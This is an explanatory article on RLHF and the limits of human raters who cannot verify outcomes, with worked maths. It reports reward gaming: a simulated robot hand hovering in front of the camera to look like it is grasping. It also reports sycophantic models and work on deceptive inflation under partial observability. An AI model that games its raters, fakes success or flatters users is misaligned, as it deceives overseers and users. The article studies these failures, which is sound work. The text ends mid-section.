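# Can human raters judge an AI's behaviour when they cannot verify the outcome?

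## What goes wrong when a rater sees the behaviour but not the result?

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on human judgement. They show people, called raters, what a system did, such as an answer, a program or a video of a robot, and ask how good it was. Developers use these ratings to train the system further and to check whether a new version is better than the old one. Some raters are paid, and others are users of a product who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

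A rating should reflect the outcome, meaning what the behaviour achieved. Sometimes a rater can verify the outcome with a check that does not depend on how convincing the behaviour looks, such as running a program or tugging at a knot. Often no such check is available, and the rater judges by appearances. How well this works is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on training, because training a system on ratings changes the appearances that raters judge by.

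### The robot hand

A standard example comes from *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about joint work with DeepMind. A simulated robot had to learn to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, which replaced a written formula for success. The robot ended up holding its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. From a single camera, a hand in front of a ball can look the same as a hand closed around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

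OpenAI described the case in three sentences and an animation, and little else is on record. It did not report how many training runs produced this behaviour, how many raters mistook the hover for a grasp, how many comparisons it took for the behaviour to develop, or whether the robot learned to grasp after the lines were added. It also did not explain how anyone discovered the problem. The ratings alone probably did not reveal it, since raters were giving a bad grasp good ratings.

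*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical paper behind the post, does not supply the missing details about grasping. It covers eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and three extra behaviours, none of which is grasping. The closest is Reacher, in which an arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. The appendices, which reproduce the instructions to raters, do not mention a gripper either. Grasping is also absent from the shorter version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings, and from DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017).

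This matters because later publications cite the paper for the case. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) does so under an animation of a simulated hand near a yellow sphere. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) adds that the robot had never touched the ball, which may well be true, but OpenAI did not write it. The most recent retelling is in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour and includes new first-hand material for 16 of them. For the robot hand, it lists only the OpenAI post. The case is good first-hand evidence that training on ratings can end like this, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

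### From two clips to a trained robot

The robot was a by-product of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that has since become standard in AI training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts by trial and error, and a reward function, usually a formula written by a programmer, scores what it does. The weak point is the formula, which can be hard to write. OpenAI's example was a backflip, which the team called "simple to judge but challenging to specify". They spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand and reported that the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one trained on human choices.

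Christiano and colleagues built on a long line of earlier work on learning from ratings, which they cite, and made the method practical for the larger neural networks of the day. Their procedure runs as a loop.

Training starts with a policy, the rule the robot uses to pick its next action from what it observes. The policy is random at first, so the robot flails. The software cuts the robot's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a rater two of them side by side.

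The rater then chooses left, right, tie, or "can't tell". A tie is recorded as half a vote for each clip, and a "can't tell" is not recorded.

Next comes the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to every moment of behaviour. Nobody gives it the right numbers. It has to find numbers that would explain the raters' choices, and for this Christiano and colleagues needed an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the score that the model gives to the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, and add the scores up over a clip $\sigma$ to get its return:

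$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand side applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between predicted and recorded choices.

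Finally, the policy trains on the reward model's scores as it would on points from a game. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of clips, raters compare some of them, the reward model changes in response, and the cycle repeats. The software chooses which clips to compare by keeping several reward models (three in most of the experiments) and favouring pairs on which their predictions differ.

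The method needs few human choices. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each standard robot task and 5,500 for the Atari games. They also trained three new behaviours. The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which one person made in under an hour while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a driving agent learned to keep level with other cars from roughly 1,300. Hired raters did most of the rating on the standard tasks, at three to five seconds a comparison, and the researchers rated the three new behaviours themselves. Leike and colleagues estimate that a person has to review around 0.1% of the behaviour.

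So a small number of quick judgments by raters shapes a large amount of the AI's training. This makes the method appealing, but it also makes consistent mistakes in those judgments a serious problem.

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers completely at random, because people slip at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. The predicted chance of a preference therefore never rises above 95%. But random mistakes are equally likely to favour either clip, so they largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The camera illusion favours the hovering hand every time, so more comparisons from the same viewpoint would increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

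The "can't tell" button has a similar limit, because it helps only when a rater notices that something is missing. In the pendulum task, for example, the researchers warned raters to expect many clips in which the pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. But a rater who mistakes a hover for a grasp has no reason to press the button, and will sincerely choose "left" or "right".

### How hovering can win with nobody meaning to deceive

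The training loop can produce the robot hand's behaviour without the robot planning anything, though most accounts, including OpenAI's, use words like "trick" and "fool" that suggest a plan. OpenAI did not publish the course of the training, so what follows is a reconstruction, but it uses only ordinary steps of the method.

The random policy waves the arm about. In a few clips, the hand happens to pass between the camera and the object, which briefly looks like the start of a grasp. A rater reasonably prefers such a clip to one in which the hand is nowhere near the object. Suppose raters do this in 90 of 100 such pairs. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the reward model fits those choices best when it scores the clip with the hand in front of the object about 2.2 points higher, since the sigmoid of 2.2 is about 0.9. The policy now gets more reward for moving the hand into the line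 of sight, so it does this more often and more steadily.

A robot can learn to hover instead of grasp even if raters don't dislike real grasps. If a real grasp and a good hover look alike on screen, raters will call a tie or split evenly, and the reward model will give both about the same score. Training will then favour the easier behaviour. A real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object at the right place with the right force, and an unpractised hand will often knock the object over in full view of the camera. Hovering only requires the hand to be in a certain region of space, so it can look right every time, while attempts to grasp sometimes fail visibly.

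The robot does not need to represent the rater, the camera or the difference between appearing to succeed and succeeding. The policy in the 2017 paper is a function from observations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise its score. *AI Deception* (2023) says the behaviour arose from the structure of the training, without the system being explicitly aware of a human evaluator. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), distinguishes deception as a deliberate strategy from deception as an incidental by-product of learning, and also describes research in which the designers intentionally build a deceptive objective into the agent. The robot hand is an example of a by-product. Whether "deception" is the right word for it is debatable, but the rater ends up with the same false belief and the policy gets the same reward either way.

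In the published robot tasks, the raters watched video, but the reward model's inputs were numerical features of the simulation. The tasks' true reward functions were simple formulas in those features. If OpenAI set up the grasping task in the same way, which the company did not state, the reward model's inputs may well have contained enough information to distinguish a hover from a grasp. The model would still have scored the hover highly, because it was trained to predict the raters' choices, and the better information would have made its predictions of their mistake more exact.

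### Outcome, rating and predicted rating

People often confuse three quantities: the true outcome (whether the hand is holding the ball), the rating a person gives after watching, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. The policy trains only on the prediction. RLHF is used in the hope that all three agree, but errors can enter both when the person rates the behaviour and when the reward model predicts the rating.

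In the robot hand example, the rating did not match the outcome. As far as anyone can tell, the reward model correctly predicted that raters would approve.

A different failure occurs when the reward model wrongly predicts how raters would judge behaviour, as the same research showed in the video game Pong. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and fell into endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent kept exploring after the feedback ended, so the reward model had to predict scores for situations no rater had judged, and its predictions could be too high. No rater had been fooled, and a person who saw the rallies could have marked them down.

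The two failures need different repairs. Christiano and colleagues concluded from Pong that raters must keep giving feedback throughout training, which works for that kind of failure because new ratings bring the prediction back towards what people really think. Krakovna and colleagues recommend additional feedback more broadly, to correct an agent that exploits inaccuracies in the reward model, and they count mistaken human feedback among the sources of these inaccuracies. This advice needs qualifying for the hovering hand, because raters watching through the same camera would have kept praising the hovering, and their ratings changed because what they could see changed.

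The 2017 paper offers a rough measure of the gap between outcome and rating in ordinary cases, because most of its tasks came with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only for scoring. They could therefore compare human raters with a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward. On the robot tasks, human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human ratings did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often matched what the program achieved with 40% fewer labels. People did better than the program on one robot task, Ant, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The exception in the other direction was the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.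 Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing.

These numbers are encouraging, but each human result comes from a single training run, and an author did the rating for two of the robot tasks. The standard versions of the robot tasks also penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty beforehand because a person watching a clip can't directly see torques. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it introduced a selection effect, because the comparison left out part of the outcome that raters could not see. The results show that people can steer a system well when success is visible on the screen, but not how well they can steer it otherwise.

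### Three reasons why a rater cannot verify

Raters fail to verify outcomes for different reasons, and the robot hand illustrates only one of them.

Raters may be unable to see the result. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and could earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. The owner sees a tidy room and is satisfied. Someone could discover the problem by opening a cabinet, but the rating is based only on how the room looks. Raters in the 2017 tasks likewise could not see the torques or the space between the hovering hand and the ball. Their instructions required them to judge only events they actually witnessed in the clip. This rule helps make ratings consistent, but it also means that raters judge what is visible in the clip, whether or not it reflects the result.

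Better views help, but even a clear view of a grasp has limits. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robotics study of grasping in cluttered scenes, compares a robot hand that relies on vision alone with one that also senses contact and force. The vision-only system can't directly measure how good its grasp is before it lifts, so it often detects a poor grip only when the lift fails, and then has to try again. People may read such scenes better than that system does, but whether fingers are merely near an object or pressing firmly on it depends partly on forces, which don't show up well in pictures. White lines can show a rater that the hand is at the right depth, but the object has to be lifted to verify the grasp.

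Another approach is to train on the measured result instead of a person's judgement. A year before the OpenAI post, Google's *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016) described 14 real robots that practised grasping in parallel, at first almost at random. Each day the researchers used the new attempts to train a network to predict the outcome of a grasp from a camera image and a possible motor command. The network's predictions then guided the robots, as the reward model's did in OpenAI's work, but they were about whether a grasp would succeed rather than whether a person would say that it had. Such a network can also be wrong, but a hand that hovers in front of the object and comes away empty counts as a failure in training, however it looked from the front. This approach only works if somebody can record the outcome, and for many of the tasks that people now give to AI systems, nobody has an easy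 way to do so.

Sometimes a rater can see everything relevant but lacks the skill or time to judge it, so another camera would not help. Suppose a shopkeeper who reads no Korean has a leaflet translated into Korean. Any errors are visible on the page, but the shopkeeper can judge only the layout. Someone fluent in Korean who has ten seconds to look at the leaflet can't judge it much better. Raters faced similar limits in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, who asked the Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before judging it because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They also found that raters shown very short clips needed a while just to work out what was happening, and they asked raters to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused.

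The result may also not exist yet when the rater judges the behaviour. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a fixed or a variable mortgage, gets a clear and friendly answer, and rates it the same evening. Whether the advice was good depends on interest rates over the following years. Neither an expert nor an extra viewpoint could determine that on the evening of the rating, though an expert might estimate the odds more accurately.

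The 2017 raters saw a second or two of play, were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and could not know what the move would lead to. This did little harm because the policy maximises the sum of predicted rewards as play goes on, not the score of a single clip. If a flashy shot in Pong leaves the paddle out of position, the agent loses the point a few seconds later. A rater may see that footage too and mark it down, and the training algorithm then counts the loss against the shot that caused it. It is therefore enough for raters to judge the short term, as long as the consequences show up in later clips while someone is still rating. In the mortgage example, the conversation ends and the rating goes into the data, but the later years of payments never appear in a clip.

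## How often do raters accept wrong work, and what do they go by?

To count raters' mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers. They therefore choose work whose outcome they can establish, for example by running a full set of tests, and hide the results, called gold labels, from the raters. Raters can make two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong work and rejecting good work. The false positive rate is the share of wrong work they accept. A single accuracy figure combines both mistakes, so it can hide a high false positive rate. For example, if 90% of the work is good, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%.

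### Code and factual answers

Programming suits this kind of test because a computer can settle questions that a reader finds hard. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a large language model (LLM). An assertion is a line of code that checks the function's result. It should do nothing when the result is right and raise an error when it is wrong. Each programmer judged whether ten assertions were correct for their functions in a session of 45 to 60 minutes.

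The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Half of the assertions were wrong by design, so an assertion that a programmer had approved was correct about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its faulty assertion seems to test for repeats but counts them in the wrong list. If the first list contains the number 1 twice, the assertion requires the result to contain it twice and raises an error even though the function worked correctly. Running the code on such a list exposes the fault, but a reader may miss it. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten programmers to think aloud, they found that people often compared the parts of an assertion with the function's written description.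 Here, the faulty line has a part that seems to match each requirement.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an earlier study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), found an even wider gap on factual answers. Crowdworkers marked errors in how-to answers, product descriptions and news summaries by five language models. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 outputs to estimate the truth. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, and the researchers found them in 20.3%. The crowdworkers could have verified much of what they read, since their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid 60 pence per pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

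These are overall rates, not paired verdicts on each answer, so they don't give an exact false positive rate. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors unless the researchers were wrong about most of the ones they found.

### Errors planted in an AI judge's scores

Raters increasingly check an AI judge's verdicts instead of the work itself. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people do this by planting errors. Its AI judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the pace suits the intended learner. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. In the first round they worked alone. In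 the second they saw the AI's score and reasons for each item, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score.

The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones without telling the experts, and had left the videos unchanged. Each wrong score was at least two points away from the original. The team kept only errors that a rater could check from the video without outside knowledge, and on which the experts' own views were reasonably clear. Of 34 altered scores, 26 met these criteria, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. The instructions warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores rather than copy them.

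An expert counted as catching an error if they rated their agreement with it 1 or 2. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught at two points off, 41% at three and 55% at four. A four-point error replaces the highest possible score with the lowest, or the reverse, and the experts still missed almost half of these. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones, though with so few items the difference may not mean much.

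The test was easy in some ways, because the experts had already formed their own opinion of every video, had been warned, and had the answer on the screen. It was also hard, because there is no objective check for teaching quality. When the experts worked alone, they agreed only moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their scores were on average 0.87 points away from the reference. A planted score that is two points off may therefore be close to an expert's own opinion. One researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, but the results barely changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' unaided scores instead.

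When errors are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate can mean that most objections are mistaken. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong. Experts with these rates would catch 22 of the 50 but also object to 95 of the 950 sound scores. Fewer than one in five of their objections would point to a real error, and whoever follows them up would soon be tempted to stop.

The experts changed their own score in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was sound. An expert who distrusts the AI's score and keeps their own has often done the right thing, so this doesn't necessarily show a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, as Dong and colleagues suggest. The narrower practical lesson is that a system that records only final scores loses most of what the experts noticed.

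One video also contained a mistake nobody had planted. Its narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is copied before the division begins. All 12 experts, working alone, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. This is one case, but it is closer to the usual problem than the planted scores are, because the error was in the work itself.

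### What raters go by

If raters are not checking the outcome, they must be responding to something else. Hosking and colleagues tested one candidate directly, a confident tone. They gave the language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The raters saw only the resulting answers. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the rates of factual error were:

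| Tone of the answers | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew bolder, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. The right-hand column is based on about 60 answers per row, so a four-point difference there is only two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the crowdworkers were less suspicious of bolder answers.

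More assertive answers also tended to get higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone is weak evidence that tone swayed the raters, since the confidence may have been justified in the better answers. But a separate analysis found that factual errors lowered the overall mark much less than refusals to answer did. Raters have to look up facts to find such errors, whereas a refusal is obvious.

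The crowdworkers also preferred longer outputs, until they became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' long and chatty style.

Raters' general impressions of an answer also affect how factual they judge it to be. As a control, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a question with an answer to a different one. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the question. Raters seem to expect errors in an answer they dislike, and presumably expect fewer in one they like.

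Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A citation supports a claim only if the cited page does, and a rater who doesn't open the page can't tell whether it does. The same review describes experienced developers who oversee coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps. Some of them trusted that the agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Passing tests is much better evidence than a confident tone, but code that passes can still fail in cases the tests don't cover.

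Explanations can have the same effect as citations. In some versions of Kaufman and Murali's assertion study, a comment in plain English accompanied the code. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments, which described the assertion wrongly or incompletely, made programmers less accurate than good ones did. They also raised programmers' average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

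Raters also favour answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Hosking and colleagues summarise their finding as that optimising a model for human preferences can make it more sycophantic and less truthful. Mitchell and colleagues report newer work in which sycophantic models endorsed users' conduct more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. Unlike the other cues, this one may lead a user who is wrong about something to mark an answer down because it is right.

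Raters have some reason to use cues such as length and confidence, because longer answers often contain more and people who know a subject often sound sure of themselves. Raters with three minutes and no gold label have to rely on some kind of cue. These may work well on average but fail on answers that are wrong and well presented.

### Wrong or merely unsteady?

So far, "mistake" has meant a judgement that conflicts with a known answer. Raters can also be inconsistent, meaning the same person judges the same thing differently on different occasions. This is a separate problem, because someone who always picks the more confident answer is consistent but often wrong.

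Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold their preferences, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people hired online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After some of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

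The 91% figure may overstate how many swaps went unnoticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason explicitly mentioned it. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the pairs were also close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and it is not very surprising that people lose track of a choice between two nearly equal options.

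The experiment also doesn't show that the first choices were wrong, and an ordinary RLHF pipeline records the first choice without swapping it. But Wu does undermine a common safeguard, asking raters to explain their choices, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made. The experiment also suggests that raters would be poor at spotting a labelling error shown to them. Wu mentions a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found by manual inspection months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

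Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in data that others had collected. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges in 683 cases, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the researchers compared ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording, and 29% of the pairs were more than 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

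The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency is not only noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because harmfulness has no gold label here. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, because those scores have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model, but they show that the choice of raters can change the verdict even when everyone answers in good faith.

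### Why more raters cannot fix a shared mistake

As with the camera illusion, extra ratings cancel random mistakes but not shared ones. To put numbers on this, write $q$ for the true quality of an answer and suppose that rater $i$ gives it the score

$$x_i = q + b + e_i$$

Here $b$ is an error that all raters share, such as extra credit for a confident tone, and $e_i$ is the rater's personal error. Assume that the personal errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average score of $n$ raters then has an expected squared error of

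$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If raters share an error of 10 points and each has a personal error of 20, a single rater is typically off by about 22 points. The average of 25 raters is off by about 11 points and the average of 400 by about 10, so paying for more than about 25 raters improves accuracy very little.

When an item misleads most raters, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. Suppose 25 raters judge an item independently. If each has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If the item is misleading and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 15% of the time. Averages such as the programmers' 49% probably mix both kinds of item, so voting would improve the verdicts on some items and worsen them on others.

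The same reasoning applies inside a reward model, which pools choices across thousands of similar pairs even when each pair has only one rater. If raters would prefer the better answer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels flip at random, the recorded preference becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If fewer than half of the labels flip, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. For example, if a fifth of the labels flip, a 90% preference becomes 74%. The reward model still ranks the better answer first, but under the Bradley-Terry formula its lead falls from 2.2 points to about 1.05.

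Wu saw this pattern after training reward models on a public preference dataset with some of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, the smaller of two models picked the preferred answer only 0.9 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell to chance only when half were flipped. Random noise therefore does fairly little harm to the ranking, but it shrinks the preferred answers' average lead in score much sooner. That lead halved at about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The effect also depends on which labels are flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact.

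Raters who share a bias can agree with each other and so seem reliable even when they are wrong. In *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written programs that call web services, two annotators judged whether 100 programs could run, without knowing the automatic results. They agreed closely with each other but matched the execution check only 55% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.05, which is close to zero. The benchmark's wider results suggest a reason. When six language models had only a short description of each task, about 70% of their programs failed because they contacted the wrong service. The rest of the code was often tidy and complete, so both annotators could reasonably infer that it would run.

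Differing definitions may explain part of that mismatch. The main execution test in *SCCGBench* requires a program to contact the service that the original programmer used, so a weather program that calls a different weather service fails even if that service works. A person who says that such a program can run may be right in the everyday sense. The annotators were not careless, since kappa reached 0.90 on narrower checks that they could answer by reading the code.

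### Easy checks, expertise and time

The error rates above are not estimates for everyday work. Kaufman and Murali chose functions for which a language model had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and dropped trivial ones. A programmer on a normal project would see a different mix, possibly with far fewer errors. Selection can also make a test easier, as when Dong and colleagues removed errors that required outside knowledge to detect.

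Raters do well when checking is easy. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong question, raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. The same people did both tasks in the same session, so the difference comes from how much work each question takes.

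It is less clear how much expertise helps. The researchers who found five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers probably knew more, but they also had more time and more reason to care, and we can't tell from the study which of these made the difference. The people who missed the mistake about meiosis were experienced teachers, but not necessarily of biology. Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies in which experts relied too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as an experienced developer working in an unfamiliar programming language. Describing raters as experts is therefore useful only if the description includes the subject they are expert in.

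The evidence on time is even weaker, because none of the studies by Hosking, Dong or Kaufman and their colleagues gave raters different amounts of time. The programmers took about five minutes on each assertion, around a hundred times as long as raters took on each comparison of robot clips in 2017, but still accepted half of the wrong assertions. Extra time probably helps more when raters use it to check the work, such as by trying an input or opening a source, than when they reread the same lines.

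Time and expertise do little to help raters who can't see the decisive information. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians agreed with each other on 93.6% of a sample of medical answers, but they flagged almost none of the answers in a task where the researchers had manipulated the model to leave out a pathology.

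## Why can training on raters' judgements reward looking good over doing well?

A rater's mistakes become more serious once a developer trains on them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this mathematically for RLHF under partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater in their model is more careful than most real ones, knows what they want, weighs the possible explanations of what they see, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value. Even with such a rater, missing information alone can make training go wrong.

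### What the reward model learns

Lang and colleagues describe an episode by the sequence of states $\vec s$ that the environment passes through, including everything off camera. The return $G(\vec s)$ is the total reward over the episode, and it measures how good the episode really was by the rater's own standards. A policy's true value is its average return over the episodes it produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{\vec s \sim \pi}\big[G(\vec s)\big]$$

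A rater who saw everything would choose episode $\vec s$ over $\vec s'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s'))\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with an added parameter $\beta$ that sets how closely the choices follow the returns. Because the sigmoid is invertible, we can infer the difference in return between any two episodes from enough choices, and these differences are enough to determine which policy is best.

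Under partial observability, the rater sees only an observation $\vec o = O(\vec s)$ of the episode $\vec s$, such as a video or a log file. Their belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ is the probability they assign to each possible episode given that observation. It can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. The rater values an observation by the return they expect under this belief, and compares two observations using the same formula as before.

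An ordinary RLHF system ignores all this and treats the choices as if the rater had seen the episodes in full. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns the return that the rater expects after seeing each episode, up to an additive constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

Training then maximises the average of this quantity:

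$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{\vec s \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big]$$

$J$ measures how well a policy does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how well it appears to do. The same applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

### The hovering robot in numbers

The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera is a useful example. The numbers below are invented and do not come from Lang and colleagues or OpenAI.

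Suppose grasping the ball is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The robot can try to grasp it, which succeeds half the time and otherwise visibly fails, or it can hover, which looks exactly like a grasp on screen. A rater who sees that image believes with probability 0.8 that the robot is holding the ball.

| What happens | What the rater sees | True return $G$ | Expected return $G_{\text{obs}}$ |
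|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | Apparent grasp | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failed attempt | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Hover | Apparent grasp | 0 | 0.8 |

Trying has a true value of $J = 0.5$ but an apparent value of $J_{\text{obs}} = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Hovering has a true value of $J = 0$ but an apparent value of $J_{\text{obs}} = 0.8$, so training on the ratings selects hovering.

A more sceptical rater would not change this, because scepticism lowers the scores of real and fake grasps by the same proportion. If the rater believes an apparent grasp with probability $b$, hovering scores $b$ and trying scores $b/2$, so hovering scores higher whenever $b > 0$. At $b = 0$ the two policies tie, and the robot can learn nothing from the ratings. An attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ scores $qb$, so when $b > 0$ trying can match hovering only if the robot grasps perfectly.

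A depth cue, like the white lines OpenAI added, reverses the order, so trying to grasp scores higher than hovering. If the rater can tell a hover from a grasp, trying scores 0.5 and hovering scores 0. The cue doesn't have to be perfect. If the rater recognises a real grasp with probability 0.9 and mistakes a hover for a grasp with probability 0.3, trying scores 0.45 and hovering scores 0.3.

Knowing the policy would also help raters. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for a rater who knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour, understands the environment and reasons perfectly. In the robot example, such a rater would give the image no credit if the robot always hovers, and full credit if it always makes honest attempts. They call this case unrealistic, and a rater who knew that much about the policy would have little need to watch the clips.

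### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To classify what can go wrong, Lang and colleagues separate the two directions in which a rater can misjudge an episode. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the rater's expectation exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short:

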